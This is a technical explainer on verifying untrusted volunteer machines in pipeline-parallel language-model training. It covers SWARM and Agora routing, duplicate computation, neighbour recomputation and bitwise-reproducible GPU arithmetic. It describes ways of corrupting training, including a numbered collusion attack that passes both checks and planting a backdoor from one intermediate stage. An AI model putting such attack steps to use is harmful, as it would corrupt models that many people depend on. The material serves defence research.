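# Running pipeline stages on several volunteers and comparing their outputs

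## How volunteers share a model, and why their outputs are not normally comparable

In volunteer training, many people train a neural network together on their own computers, which exchange data over the internet. If the network is small, every volunteer can hold a complete copy of it. A large language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and training it takes more memory than a home graphics card (GPU) has, so the volunteers divide the model among themselves, usually by layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one large table of numbers into another. A volunteer can hold a few consecutive layers, receive the table from the layers below, and send the result to whoever holds the layers above. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism.

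When volunteers share a model, each one depends on numbers that a stranger computed. The stranger's machine may be faulty, or its owner may want the reward without doing the work, or may want to damage the model. One defence is to give the same input to two or more volunteers who hold the same layers and compare what they return. In normal operation, no two volunteers receive the same input, so their outputs can't be compared this way.

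Training of this kind has already been done at large scale. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, whose owners joined and left at will. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a run with 100 billion parameters that lasted about two days. That run used rented datacentre GPUs, so it is evidence about size and speed but not about training on strangers' machines.

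### One micro-batch through the pipeline

A stage is a group of consecutive layers, and a replica is one volunteer machine that holds a stage. Training text moves through the stages in micro-batches, which are small sets of samples processed together. The pipeline holds several micro-batches at once, so the early stages do not sit idle while the late ones compute.

Call one micro-batch $h_0$. In the forward pass, the first stage applies its layers to $h_0$ and obtains $h_1$, the second stage turns $h_1$ into $h_2$, and in general

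$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s),$$

where $f_s$ stands for the layers of stage $s$ and $\theta_s$ for their weights. The numbers $h_s$ that a stage sends onward are its activations. There are a great many of them. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, works through a model of 7.5 billion parameters in which the activations for a single sample of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) take up 67 megabytes, or some 17 million numbers. The last stage turns its result into predictions of each next token and checks them against the real text. That yields one number, the loss $L$, which is lower the better the predictions were.

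The backward pass then works out how each weight should change, going from the last stage to the first. Stage $s$ receives the activation gradients $g_s = \partial L/\partial h_s$, a table of the same size as its activations that gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of them. From these the stage computes $g_{s-1} = \partial L/\partial h_{s-1}$, which it sends to the previous stage, and the weight gradients $\partial L/\partial \theta_s$, which give the effect on the loss of a small change in each of its own weights. The replica adds the weight gradients to a running total, which it keeps.

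A stage needs its original input $h_{s-1}$ again for the backward pass. In Agora, the replica does not store this input. Instead, the process that routes the micro-batch keeps every stage's input and resends it with the activation gradients, and the replica repeats its forward pass before starting the backward pass. Keeping these inputs outside the replica also makes it easier to send them elsewhere.

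Once the replicas of a stage have together processed enough samples, they average their weight gradients in a step called all-reduce, and each applies the same update to its weights. Some newer systems synchronize replicas less strictly. In Agora, each replica updates its weights using only its own gradients, and every 20 steps the replicas of a stage average a small part of their weights. The replicas' weights stay close but are not identical.

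### SWARM: pools of interchangeable replicas

The simplest pipeline has one machine per stage. This works in a datacentre but fails on the internet, where one machine leaving stops the whole chain and the slowest machine limits its speed. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) replaced the single machine at each stage with a pool of machines, and the later volunteer pipelines build on their design. Avraham and colleagues describe Agora's scheme as closest to SWARM, and Cruz names SWARM as an inspiration for the routing in Orion-100B.

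In SWARM each stage has a replica pool, meaning all the machines that hold that stage at the time. No machine has a fixed partner above or below it. A process called a trainer takes a micro-batch, picks one replica from the first pool, waits for the activations, picks a replica from the second pool, and so on to the last stage and back again. The trainer holds no weights and needs no GPU. Many trainers run side by side, each with its own micro-batches. (The most recent Pluralis run does without central trainers. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, Pluralis-13B, of September 2026, routed micro-batches directly from peer to peer.)

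Trainers choose replicas by measured speed. For each replica, the trainer keeps a moving average of its response time and a running total of the processing time assigned to it. The trainer sends the next micro-batch to the replica with the smallest total, then adds that replica's average response time to its total. A replica that is twice as fast as another therefore gets twice as many micro-batches. If a replica returns an error or does not answer in time, the trainer bans it and sends the micro-batch to another replica. The ban ends when the banned replica next announces itself in the shared directory of who serves which stage, which each replica does every few minutes.

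A pool can also end up with too few machines when members leave. At a fixed interval, 300 seconds in the main experiment, the machines measure how much work is queuing at each stage, and the least busy replica of the least loaded stage moves to the most loaded one. It downloads the current weights and the statistics the update rule needs from its new neighbours, then resumes work. New machines join the same way.

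Ryabinin and colleagues used these mechanisms to train a language model for about four weeks on 400 cloud GPUs that the provider could take back at any moment, and the learning curve was similar to that of a conventional run. SWARM can continue as long as every stage has one working replica and at least one trainer is running, because the replicas of a stage hold identical weights by construction and any of them can take over a request that another drops.

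All of this guards against crashes. If a replica promptly returns a table of the right shape but with wrong numbers, there is no error or timeout, and the trainer passes the table on. Snewin points out that a worker may send random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones. Routing by speed makes this problem worse, because a replica that skips the computation answers sooner, and SWARM's rule sends more micro-batches to faster replicas.

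Deployed systems have not closed this gap. In Node-0, the earlier Pluralis run that Snewin describes, the only protection was a check that participants were running the right code, which he calls a weak form of verification. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora lists defence against hostile peers as future work. When the team behind Orion-100B opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to anyone in June 2025, the run collapsed almost immediately. Cruz blames a combination of overload and adversarial attacks.

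### Same weights, different inputs

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the next stage cannot detect an error in what it receives. It receives only the previous stage's output, and even if that is a table of zeros, it cannot establish that the table should have been different and can only compute on it. The error may also grow as it passes through later stages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) warns that corruption from an early stage sometimes becomes visible only several stages later, where an honest machine then comes under suspicion.

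In other forms of distributed training, a coordinator can compare the values that machines send in. In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model, computes weight gradients from its own share of the data and sends them in. The shares differ, but each machine is estimating how the loss over the whole training set depends on the weights. Honest estimates therefore tend to be close to one another, and a coordinator can discard those that are far off. Lu and colleagues argue that these methods do not carry over to a pipeline because it lacks comparable values. Activations depend on the particular text being processed, so two honest replicas will return very different activations if one receives a recipe and the other a court judgment.

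A naive comparison worked badly in an experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues. They had dishonest replicas send old activations instead of fresh ones, and flagged any replica whose output was too far from the current average of its stage. The test caught every dishonest replica, but only 23% of the replicas it flagged were dishonest. Training still ended at a loss of 6.2, compared with about 3.8 in a healthy run.

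Lu and colleagues considered a single pipeline with one holder for each stage. In SWARM, a pool of several machines holds the same layers, but this alone does not remove the difficulty. The replicas of a stage share weights, but each processes a different micro-batch so that eight replicas can do eight times the work of one. Their outputs are comparable only if someone deliberately sends the same input to more than one of them.

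The pool makes the second request easy because the second machine already has the weights in memory and the trainer already has the input. In a pipeline without pools, somebody would first have to load a second copy of the layers onto another machine. With a pool, the extra work is one more transfer each way and one more run of the layers. Both replicas apply the same function to the same numbers, so any difference beyond rounding and small drift in the weights means at least one of them is wrong.

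A designer can use duplicate work in several ways:

- Full duplication sends every micro-batch to two or more replicas of each stage and compares the outputs.
- A majority vote asks at least three replicas and accepts the output that more than half of them return.
- Spot comparison sends only a random share of the micro-batches to a second replica.
- In recomputation by a neighbouring stage, the machine at stage $s$ also holds the layers of stage $s-1$ and reruns them to check what it has received.

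Lu and colleagues themselves propose recomputation by a neighbour. This needs no pool, but every machine that does the checking must hold a second set of weights in memory.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject duplication because it takes too much compute. Their alternative, SENTINEL, keeps a running average of each stage's past outputs and flags any replica whose output is too far from it. This finds unusual outputs, which are not always the wrong ones. In their tests, it missed every replica that reversed the sign of its activation gradients, which comparison with a single honest duplicate would have exposed immediately. The attack raised the final loss only slightly, from 3.82 to 3.89.

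### A running example

The main test bed in *SENTINEL* is the running example below. It has 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with 8 replicas each, and 2 of the 8 replicas in every stage are dishonest. Sixteen stages is a realistic length. Orion-100B had 16 stages with three replicas each, and Pluralis-8B had seven stages.

Suppose that there are no checks and that the trainer picks evenly within each pool. The replica it picks at any one stage is honest with probability 6/8, or 0.75. The micro-batch meets only honest replicas if this happens sixteen times in a row, which has probability

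$$0.75^{16} \approx 0.01.$$

In the example, about 99 in 100 micro-batches pass through at least one dishonest machine, and the average micro-batch passes through four. When Dolatabadi and colleagues ran their system on SWARM, each weight update used 512 samples, split into 128 micro-batches of four. At the example's rate, about one of those 128 would pass through only honest machines.

The clean share is this low mainly because the pipeline is long. Even with only one dishonest replica in each pool of eight, it is just 12%. The 1% figure holds only if the backward pass returns to the replicas that ran the forward pass, as it does in Agora. If the trainer chooses replicas again for the backward pass, the micro-batch goes through 32 selections instead, and its chance of avoiding every dishonest replica falls to about 0.01%. Routing by speed lowers that chance further if dishonest machines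 save time by skipping the computation.

A dishonest machine may send false outputs only some of the time, and not every false output does much damage. The measured effects vary widely. In *SENTINEL*'s experiments, with a quarter of each pool dishonest and a quarter of those active at once, replacing activations with zeros raised the final loss from 3.8 to 11.8. That is the loss of a model guessing uniformly among about 128,000 tokens, so the training had achieved nothing. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models while an attacker flipped the sign of one stage's activations. With the attack active in 70% of iterations, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 53 to 3,226 on web text. At 30% the results were erratic, and on one dataset the attacked model did better than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that their clean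 models were overfitting, which makes the 30% figures a poor guide to how many false outputs a training run can tolerate.

Both teams assume that the first and last stages are honest, as is common in this work. Lu and colleagues treat these stages as immune because they supply the data and the labels. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that they need protection because they handle user data and compute the loss. In practice, the operator of the run would have to provide the machines for both stages. Otherwise, a dishonest last stage could start the backward pass from false activation gradients. Comparing replicas at the other stages would not expose this, because honest replicas given the same false input return the same output. Even when the first and last stages are honest, the stages between them can be attacked. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker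 who holds one intermediate stage, sees neither the input nor the output text, and uses that stage to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In the running example, making the first and last stages honest leaves 14 stages exposed and raises the share of clean micro-batches from 1% to 1.8%.

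## Choosing what to duplicate and who compares the results

A replica produces activations, activation gradients and weight gradients, and a dishonest one can compute some of these correctly while falsifying others. The designer of a check therefore has to decide which of them a second replica should recompute. The designer also has to choose which machine compares the results, because that machine may belong to a volunteer too.

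### Activations and activation gradients

Activations are the easiest to check because a second replica of stage $s$ needs only the input $h_{s-1}$ and one run through its layers to return its own version of $h_s$. If the two versions match and at least one replica is honest, the output is correct for that input. The input may still be false, so the comparisons have to form a chain. If the first stage is honest and every later stage receives exactly the table that passed the previous comparison, the activations are correct at every stage.

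This leaves the backward pass unchecked, and an attacker can do as much damage there. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, setting activation gradients to 1 raised the final loss from 3.8 to 10.6, and adding random noise to them raised it to 10.8. Lu and colleagues attacked OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, in 70% of iterations while fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. Flipping the sign of the activations raised the model's perplexity from 30 to 52, while sending random noise in place of the activation gradients raised it to 2,128.

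To check activation gradients, the second replica needs both $h_{s-1}$ and $g_s$, which the routing process already holds in a system like Agora. The replica repeats the forward pass, runs the backward pass and returns its own $g_{s-1}$. It should then discard the weight gradients it has computed, or the micro-batch will count twice in the next update.

Activations still need to be checked even when activation gradients match. A replica can send a false $h_s$ to the next stage, then run its backward pass honestly on whatever $g_s$ comes back. Its $g_{s-1}$ will match that of an honest replica given the same $g_s$, even though the false activations have already distorted $g_s$.

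### Weight gradients

Suppose a trainer compares both kinds of output on every micro-batch and finds no mismatch. The replica can still submit a false weight gradient. A single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so that $y = Wx$, shows why. In the backward pass the layer receives $g = \partial L/\partial y$, and the replica computes two products from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^\top.$$

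The replica sends $W^\top g$ to the previous stage and adds $g\,x^\top$ to its running total. A correct $W^\top g$ is no evidence that the replica computed $g\,x^\top$ or added it to the total unchanged. Volunteers may cheat here to save computation as well as to sabotage training. The two products and the forward pass each take the same amount of arithmetic, so skipping $g\,x^\top$ saves about a third of the replica's matrix arithmetic, or about a quarter if the replica has to repeat its forward pass.

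In SWARM, the trainer cannot detect errors in the weight gradients because the gradients never pass through it. A designer who wants to check them by duplication has two options.

The replica could report its weight gradient for each micro-batch, but this is a lot of data because the gradient has one number for every weight. At 16 bits per number, the gradient for a stage with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes, compared with 67 megabytes for the activations of one sample in Snewin's example.

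Alternatively, a second replica could process every micro-batch that the original received since the last update, and the two could compare their total weight gradients once, before the all-reduce. This requires far fewer transfers of weight gradients, but the second replica has to repeat all of the original's work. It can't process only a random sample of the micro-batches, because leaving out even one would make the totals differ.

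In *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, 2025), each replica updates its own weights for 50 steps before synchronizing with its pool. It then contributes the difference between its weights before and after those steps. To check that contribution by duplication, another machine would have to start from the same weights and replay all 50 steps.

Replicas must be checked before their weight gradients are averaged. If eight replicas average their gradients equally, an attacker can shift the average by $\delta$ by adding $8\delta$ to one replica's gradient. All eight then apply the same shifted update and hold the same corrupted weights. When a trainer later sends one input to any two of them, both compute $f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s)$ with the same wrong $\theta_s$, and their outputs match. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence against hidden behaviour, which an attacker can implant from a single intermediate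 stage, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*.

The outlier tests used in data parallelism can also guard the all-reduce within a pool without duplicate work, because the pool's replicas all compute gradients for the same weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not analyze dishonesty in the all-reduce, but they recommend such tests for it. In a run where three of every eight replicas were dishonest, they replaced the ordinary average with Krum and then with Bulyan, two rules that discard contributions far from the rest. The final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, compared with 3.83 under the ordinary average. An outlier test can therefore run alongside a check on outputs with little increase in loss. However, the dishonest replicas falsified only what they sent between stages, so the run did not test how well these rules would stop a false weight gradient. An outlier test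 also has to tolerate the natural spread among honest replicas, so an attacker can still make small shifts in a consistent direction.

### Where the comparison takes place

In SWARM, the trainer is the obvious choice to compare the results. It already handles every input and output, so it can send one input to two replicas and compare the tables they return, which requires no GPU. But the trainer has to be trusted, because a dishonest one could skip the comparison, pass a false table to the next stage, or send different inputs to two honest replicas and report one of them as faulty.

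In the design of Ryabinin and colleagues, trainers run on the participants' own machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues have the operator run them centrally, and argue that the operator can afford it. At their cloud prices, a trainer costs about 15 cents an hour and a GPU machine for a model of 4 billion parameters about $1.21. Their SWARM experiment used 32 trainers for 128 workers, which at those prices would cost about $5 an hour for the trainers and $155 for the workers. If volunteers had to run trainers, the system would need a means of authentication, which Dolatabadi and colleagues leave to future work. In a design without central trainers, such as Pluralis-13B, the operator would first have to add back a machine that the data passes through.

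The next stage can also check the output, either by comparing the outputs of two replicas or by keeping a copy of the previous stage's layers and recomputing the output itself. Neither method needs a machine that everyone trusts, but both rely on another volunteer to do the check. A dishonest volunteer can report a false mismatch against an honest replica or accept a false output from an accomplice.

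A trusted server between the stages avoids this. If the operator runs the trainers, the trainers already fill that role. An ordinary processor is enough to compare two tables, whereas recomputing the outputs would require a GPU and the weights of every stage being checked.

Checking only at the end requires the fewest comparisons. The operator sends each micro-batch through two separate chains of replicas and compares the results. The best values to compare are the activation gradients that arrive back at the first stage, because they depend on every activation and activation gradient computed on the way. One comparison covers the whole pipeline, except for the weight gradients.

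The trouble is that a mismatch at the end does not identify the faulty machine. In the running example, with honest first and last stages, two chains pass through 28 replicas at the 14 exposed stages, and on average seven of these are dishonest. If dishonest replicas always send false outputs, the two chains agree only when all 28 are honest. The probability of this is

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{14} \approx 0.00016,$$

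or about one micro-batch in 6,000. Almost every comparison would fail, and each failure would leave the operator with 28 suspects. Looking for the machine with the strangest output doesn't solve this, because an early fault also distorts the outputs of the honest machines after it. In the detector of Dolatabadi and colleagues, a verifier that flags a replica therefore tells the verifiers of later stages to treat anomalies in that micro-batch as the result of the earlier fault.

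The operator can locate the fault from a record of each stage's output. At the earliest stage where the two chains' outputs differ, both replicas received the same input, so at least one of them is wrong. *Verde (2025)* applies this principle to machines that each run a whole training program. Each machine issues commitments, which are short values that fix what its results were. A referee uses these to find the training step where two machines diverge, and then the first operation within that step where they diverge. Recomputing that operation can take a hundredth of the communication and computing needed for the whole step.

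Comparing outputs stage by stage avoids having to search for where a fault occurred. When both replicas of a stage receive the same input, a mismatch casts suspicion only on those two. If an earlier fault went undetected, two honest replicas still agree, so neither is suspected.

### Recomputation by a neighbouring stage

The idea of giving a machine its neighbour's layers came from work on how to keep training when machines disappear. *Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained models on cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back with little warning. Each machine held its own layers and those of the next stage. After running its own layers on a micro-batch, it already had the input for the next stage's layers, so it ran those too. It did much of this extra work when it would otherwise have been waiting for its neighbours. If a machine disappeared, the one before it took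 over its stage.

Bamboo repeated the backward pass only after a machine was lost, because repeating it every time would have slowed the training of a BERT language model by 72% instead of 20%. A design that checks activation gradients cannot postpone the repeated backward pass in this way. Bamboo never compared the redundant outputs with the originals. It detected missing machines by their broken network connections, and Thorpe and colleagues were not concerned with machines that stay connected and return false results.

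*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the 2023 paper, turned the idea into the first published checking scheme for pipelines. It reversed the direction of copying, so that each stage holds a copy of the previous stage's layers and can check the table it has just received. *Position* calls a stage's own layers and this copy together a duplicated block.

Stage $s-1$ sends stage $s$ its output $h_{s-1}$ together with the input it claims to have used, $\tilde h_{s-2}$. Stage $s-2$ also sends its output $h_{s-2}$ straight to stage $s$, over a link that skips the stage between them. Stage $s$ then tests whether

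$$\tilde h_{s-2} = h_{s-2} \quad \text{(input check)},$$

$$f_{s-1}(\tilde h_{s-2};\, \theta_{s-1}) = h_{s-1} \quad \text{(output check)}.$$

If either test fails, it raises an alert. Without the input check, stage $s-1$ could run its layers correctly on a made-up input and pass the output check.

Lu and colleagues describe the backward pass as the mirror image of the forward pass. This needs some adjustment, because stage $s$ receives activation gradients from stage $s+1$, but its duplicated block contains a copy of stage $s-1$. To check the gradients it receives, each stage would also need a copy of the next stage's layers. Alternatively, stage $s-1$ could send its activation gradients to stage $s$, which can check them using its copy of stage $s-1$.

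The copy and the original must also stay identical throughout training, and whether the scheme protects the weights depends on how the copy is updated. If stage $s$ takes the new weights from stage $s-1$, a false update enters both versions and the output check still passes. If stage $s$ instead computes the copy's update itself, a false update at stage $s-1$ makes the two versions differ, and the next output check fails. Stage $s$ can do this because it receives $h_{s-2}$ over the skip link and computes $g_{s-1}$ in its own backward pass, but it has to compute a second set of weight gradients.

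An alert from stage $s+1$ leaves three suspects:

- Stage $s+1$ may have raised a false alarm.
- Stage $s$ may have sent a false input or output.
- Stage $s-1$ may have sent the correct table to stage $s$ and a different one over the skip link.

Lu and colleagues add a trusted central server to narrow down which stages could be at fault. Every stage sends its output to the server, which forwards it to the stages that need it. Stage $s-1$ can then no longer send two versions of its output, so only stages $s$ and $s+1$ remain under suspicion.

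The server skips both stages without deciding between them and sends $h_{s-1}$ to stage $s+2$, so the micro-batch passes through a shorter model. Stage $s-1$ does not update its weights in that iteration, because stage $s$ holds a copy of its layers that would otherwise fall behind. For the same reason, stage $s+2$ does not update its copy of stage $s+1$.

Skipping both stages preserves the work already done on the iteration, but it always removes an honest stage along with the dishonest one. In a six-stage pipeline, one alert removes a third of the stages for that iteration. The scheme never expels the dishonest stage, so that stage could raise a false alarm in every iteration and keep its honest neighbour out of training.

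### What the experiments measured

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, splitting each across six machines with a mix of GPUs. In the main test, the attacker flipped the sign of one stage's activations (in half of the iterations, according to the 2023 version). The table gives the resulting perplexities, where lower is better.

| Model | arXiv abstracts: clean | attacked | defended | Web text: clean | attacked | defended |
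|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 22.6 | 601.9 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 3,563.6 | 34.9 |
| Bloom-560M | 67.2 | 1,682.9 | 22.5 | 122.3 | 3,984.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 35.3 | 185.1 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 2,435.2 | 36.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 59.1 | 818.4 | 27.9 | 102.9 | 3,077.2 | 52.6 |

In all eight cases the defended model recovered from the attack and did better than the model that nobody had attacked. Lu and colleagues again suspect that the clean models overfitted, learning their training text too closely and doing worse on new text. Skipping stages in some iterations makes overfitting harder, and researchers sometimes leave out layers at random for the same reason. The 2023 version adds that the team had switched off dropout, a common protection against overfitting that randomly sets some numbers to zero, because it would have made the copies disagree with the originals.

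Nobody tested this explanation, though it is plausible. A clean model trained with the same amount of random skipping would have shown how much of the gain came from skipping alone. Without that comparison, the table shows that the models withstood the attack, but not how much skipping hurt their performance. The benefit may also disappear when a model trains from scratch on text it sees only once, because there is much less overfitting to prevent.

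Lu and colleagues also compared skipping with restarting the iteration after each alert. Skipping gave a lower training loss at most points in the run. Both versions used the same detection method, so the comparison tests recovery, not how often the checks catch an attack.

### The claim of 100% detection

Lu and colleagues claim a "100% detection strategy" in the abstract of their 2024 paper, but they did not measure this figure. They say their experiments do not assess detection separately because they have already proved logically that it works. Dolatabadi and colleagues later credited duplicate work with 100% precision and recall in a comparison with their own method, but they present that comparison as conceptual. They also describe a different arrangement, in which half of the workers repeat the other half's work.

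The logical argument holds if, as it assumes, the checker has the right weights, the copies compute identical results and the attacker controls only one stage. A lone attacker at stage $s-1$ can pass a false table forward only by reporting a false input, which fails the input check at stage $s$, or by reporting the true input and a false output, which fails the output check.

Two neighbouring stages that collude can pass both checks. Suppose the same attacker controls stages $s$ and $s+1$, and all other stages are honest.

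1. Stage $s-1$ sends its correct output $h_{s-1}$ to stage $s$, and also to stage $s+1$ over the skip link.
2. Stage $s$ sends a false output $h_s^*$ to stage $s+1$. It sends the same $h_s^*$ to stage $s+2$ over the skip link.
3. Stage $s+1$ is the only other machine with the layers of stage $s$, so only its output check could expose $h_s^*$. It raises no alert.
4. Stage $s+1$ runs its own layers correctly on $h_s^*$ and obtains $h_{s+1}^*$. It sends both tables to stage $s+2$.
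5. Stage $s+2$ performs the input check. The $h_s^*$ from stage $s+1$ equals the $h_s^*$ from the skip link, so the check passes.
6. Stage $s+2$ performs the output check. Its copy of stage $s+1$'s layers turns $h_s^*$ into $h_{s+1}^*$, so this check passes too.

The later stages then process the false data correctly, and their checks also pass. The trusted server doesn't prevent this, because it forwards tables without recomputing them.

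Such pairs can be common. In a six-stage pipeline with honest first and last stages, two dishonest stages placed at random are neighbours half the time. If the machines in the running example used this scheme, with one attacker controlling all the dishonest replicas and a trainer that picks evenly within each pool, about 51% of micro-batches would pass through at least one pair of dishonest neighbours.

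Thorpe and colleagues' system, Bamboo, has the same weak point, because it cannot recover by redundant computation when two neighbouring machines disappear together. They therefore placed neighbours in different zones of the cloud. In their record of one day on Amazon's cloud, 120 of the 127 times machines disappeared, only a single zone was affected, so neighbours in different zones rarely disappeared together. The operator of a volunteer run can't separate an attacker's machines this way without knowing which ones they are.

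The operator can, however, control when an attacker learns which machine will check an output. In the fixed pipeline of Lu and colleagues, stage $s$ always has the same successor, so the attacker can tell in advance whether a false output will pass. If replicas choose the next machine, a dishonest one can choose another of the attacker's machines. A SWARM trainer picks the next replica only after receiving the current replica's output. In the running example, three quarters of the candidates are honest, so an attacker who can't predict the choice risks detection with every false output. The same precaution works when the trainer compares two replicas from one pool, if it picks the second after the first has answered, though the second may also belong to the attacker.

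## Making honest replicas return matching outputs

All of these checks depend on two honest replicas returning the same table when they receive the same input. Volunteers' machines often return different tables because they round numbers differently and may hold slightly different weights. A check that doesn't allow for these differences will flag honest volunteers as dishonest.

### Rounding differences

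A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits, so it has to round the result of almost every addition. The total then depends on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0.$$

FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart. In the second sum, −65,503 therefore rounds back to −65,504, and the 1 disappears.

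Every number in a stage's output is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results, but GPU models differ in how they do this. Badash and colleagues tested Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply matrices. They found that the Ampere generation adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the later Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit during the addition. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences. Some hardware multiplies and adds in a single step and rounds once, while other hardware rounds twice. Apple's GPUs turn the very smallest numbers into zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

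Two identical GPUs can also return different outputs. The software library usually has several kernels (GPU routines) for the same operation, and each may add numbers in a different order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that libraries choose a kernel based on the shape of the data, the hardware and sometimes a quick timing test. Some kernels, especially in the backward pass, add partial results in whatever order they finish, so even a single GPU can return different numbers on two runs.

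Batch shape matters for the same reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a kernel splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. If one replica processes a micro-batch alone and another groups it with three others to save time, their outputs may differ. Grouping causes larger differences in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the experts in a layer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the other tokens in the batch can affect which experts a token passes through.

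Dropout makes honest outputs differ widely unless both replicas set the same numbers to zero, so Lu and colleagues switched it off. Different GPUs turn the same random seed into different sequences, so giving both replicas the same seed is not enough. Donaghy and colleagues instead compute each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the table, so every machine gets the same one. In SWARM, the trainer could send the seed with the micro-batch.

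Compression can also cause mismatches. Ryabinin and colleagues compressed activations and gradients to 8 bits, which leaves at most 256 levels for each number. Two nearly equal values usually round to the same level, but if they lie on either side of a rounding boundary, they end up a whole level apart. If honest values differ by a thousandth of a level, about one number in a thousand lands on a different level, or some 17,000 of the 17 million in Snewin's example. The trainer should also send both replicas the same compressed input, because compressing it twice could produce two different inputs.

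### Different weights

Rounding causes small differences, but different weights can cause larger ones that affect the whole table. The replicas of a SWARM stage stay identical only if each applies the averaged gradient with the same rounding, but Ryabinin and colleagues ran some tests on pools that mixed T4 and A100 GPUs. If two such GPUs round the update differently, their weights diverge in the last bits, and the next update starts from the diverged values. Ryabinin and colleagues did not measure this drift. An operator can remove it by having the replicas average their weights periodically, provided one machine computes each average and sends it to the rest.

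SWARM also allows delayed parameter updates, in which a replica computes an update while processing the next batch. One replica may then be using the new weights while another still uses the old ones. To prevent false mismatches, the trainer can specify in each request which version of the weights to use, and replicas can keep the previous version for a while if they have the memory for a second copy.

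Replicas can also report a hash of their weights, a short value that changes if any weight changes. In *Verde*, hashing the weights and update statistics of a billion-parameter model took about 2.5 seconds on an Apple M3. A dishonest replica can report the right hash and then use other weights, so these hashes only help avoid false mismatches between honest replicas.

Version numbers help less when replicas update independently. In DiLoCo-SWARM, the replicas share a version only once every 50 steps. If the trainer compares outputs only right after synchronization, it can check one step in 50, and a dishonest replica can act honestly during that step. Agora's replicas never share a version, because they average only a small part of their weights each time.

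The alternative is to replay the replica's whole sequence of work from a known starting point. The second machine needs the starting weights and update statistics, every input and random seed, and the order in which the replica processed its micro-batches. The order matters because the running total of weight gradients is rounded after each addition. Donaghy and colleagues also had to replace division with multiplication when averaging, because ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs carry out division differently. With these precautions, a single machine can replay a training step that originally ran on 48 GPUs.

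### Making the arithmetic exact

One remedy is to make all replicas compute the same bits. RepOps, the library behind *Verde*, does this by fixing the order of additions. In a matrix product, each output is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

The outputs do not depend on one another, so RepOps lets the GPU compute many at once. RepOps adds the terms of each sum one after another in a fixed order.

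*Verde*'s introduction puts the extra time for large matrix products at under 30%, compared with PyTorch and NVIDIA's cuDNN library. In its benchmarks, however, the overhead settles at about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a consumer card a volunteer might own. The overhead is higher for training a whole model, at 67% for a billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 and 374% on a T4. All these tests used 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time.

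Donaghy and colleagues later used RepOps to train a model of 1.6 billion parameters, and their system was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch. Much of the difference from the *Verde* figures probably comes from the baseline. *Verde* compared 32-bit RepOps with 32-bit PyTorch, while Donaghy and colleagues used optimized 16-bit PyTorch as their baseline, which is closer to what a training run would otherwise use. Training this much slower uses more computing time than running every micro-batch on three ordinary replicas.

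A fixed order is also not always enough. Rhyner and colleagues note that GPUs from different vendors round intermediate results differently in low-precision formats, so even the same order can give different bits. Their system, CertiSum, avoids rounding within the sum. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each value is a small multiple of a scale shared by a block of 32. All the products in a sum are then whole multiples $a_k b_k$ of one common unit. If

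$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24},$$

no partial sum exceeds $2^{24}$ units, and a 32-bit floating-point number can hold every one of them exactly. (CertiSum also checks that the unit itself is neither too large nor too small.) The order of addition then makes no difference.

Over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix-product outputs. CertiSum tests whether 24 bits are enough using statistics that take little compute to collect, and uses slower exact arithmetic where the test fails or would rarely succeed. The weights stayed bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA datacentre GPUs. The method takes much less compute than RepOps, but its speed depends on built-in support for MXFP4, which older consumer cards lack.

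Exact matching requires less overhead if all the machines have the same GPU model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes kernels that always divide and combine the work in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one input does not depend on what else is in the batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, has both properties throughout. For replicas with different numbers of GPUs, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) arranges the additions in a binary tree that stays the same however many GPUs share it.

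| Method | Where outputs match | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| RepOps, in *Verde* | Different NVIDIA GPUs, 32-bit numbers | 67% more training time on an A100, 374% on a T4 |
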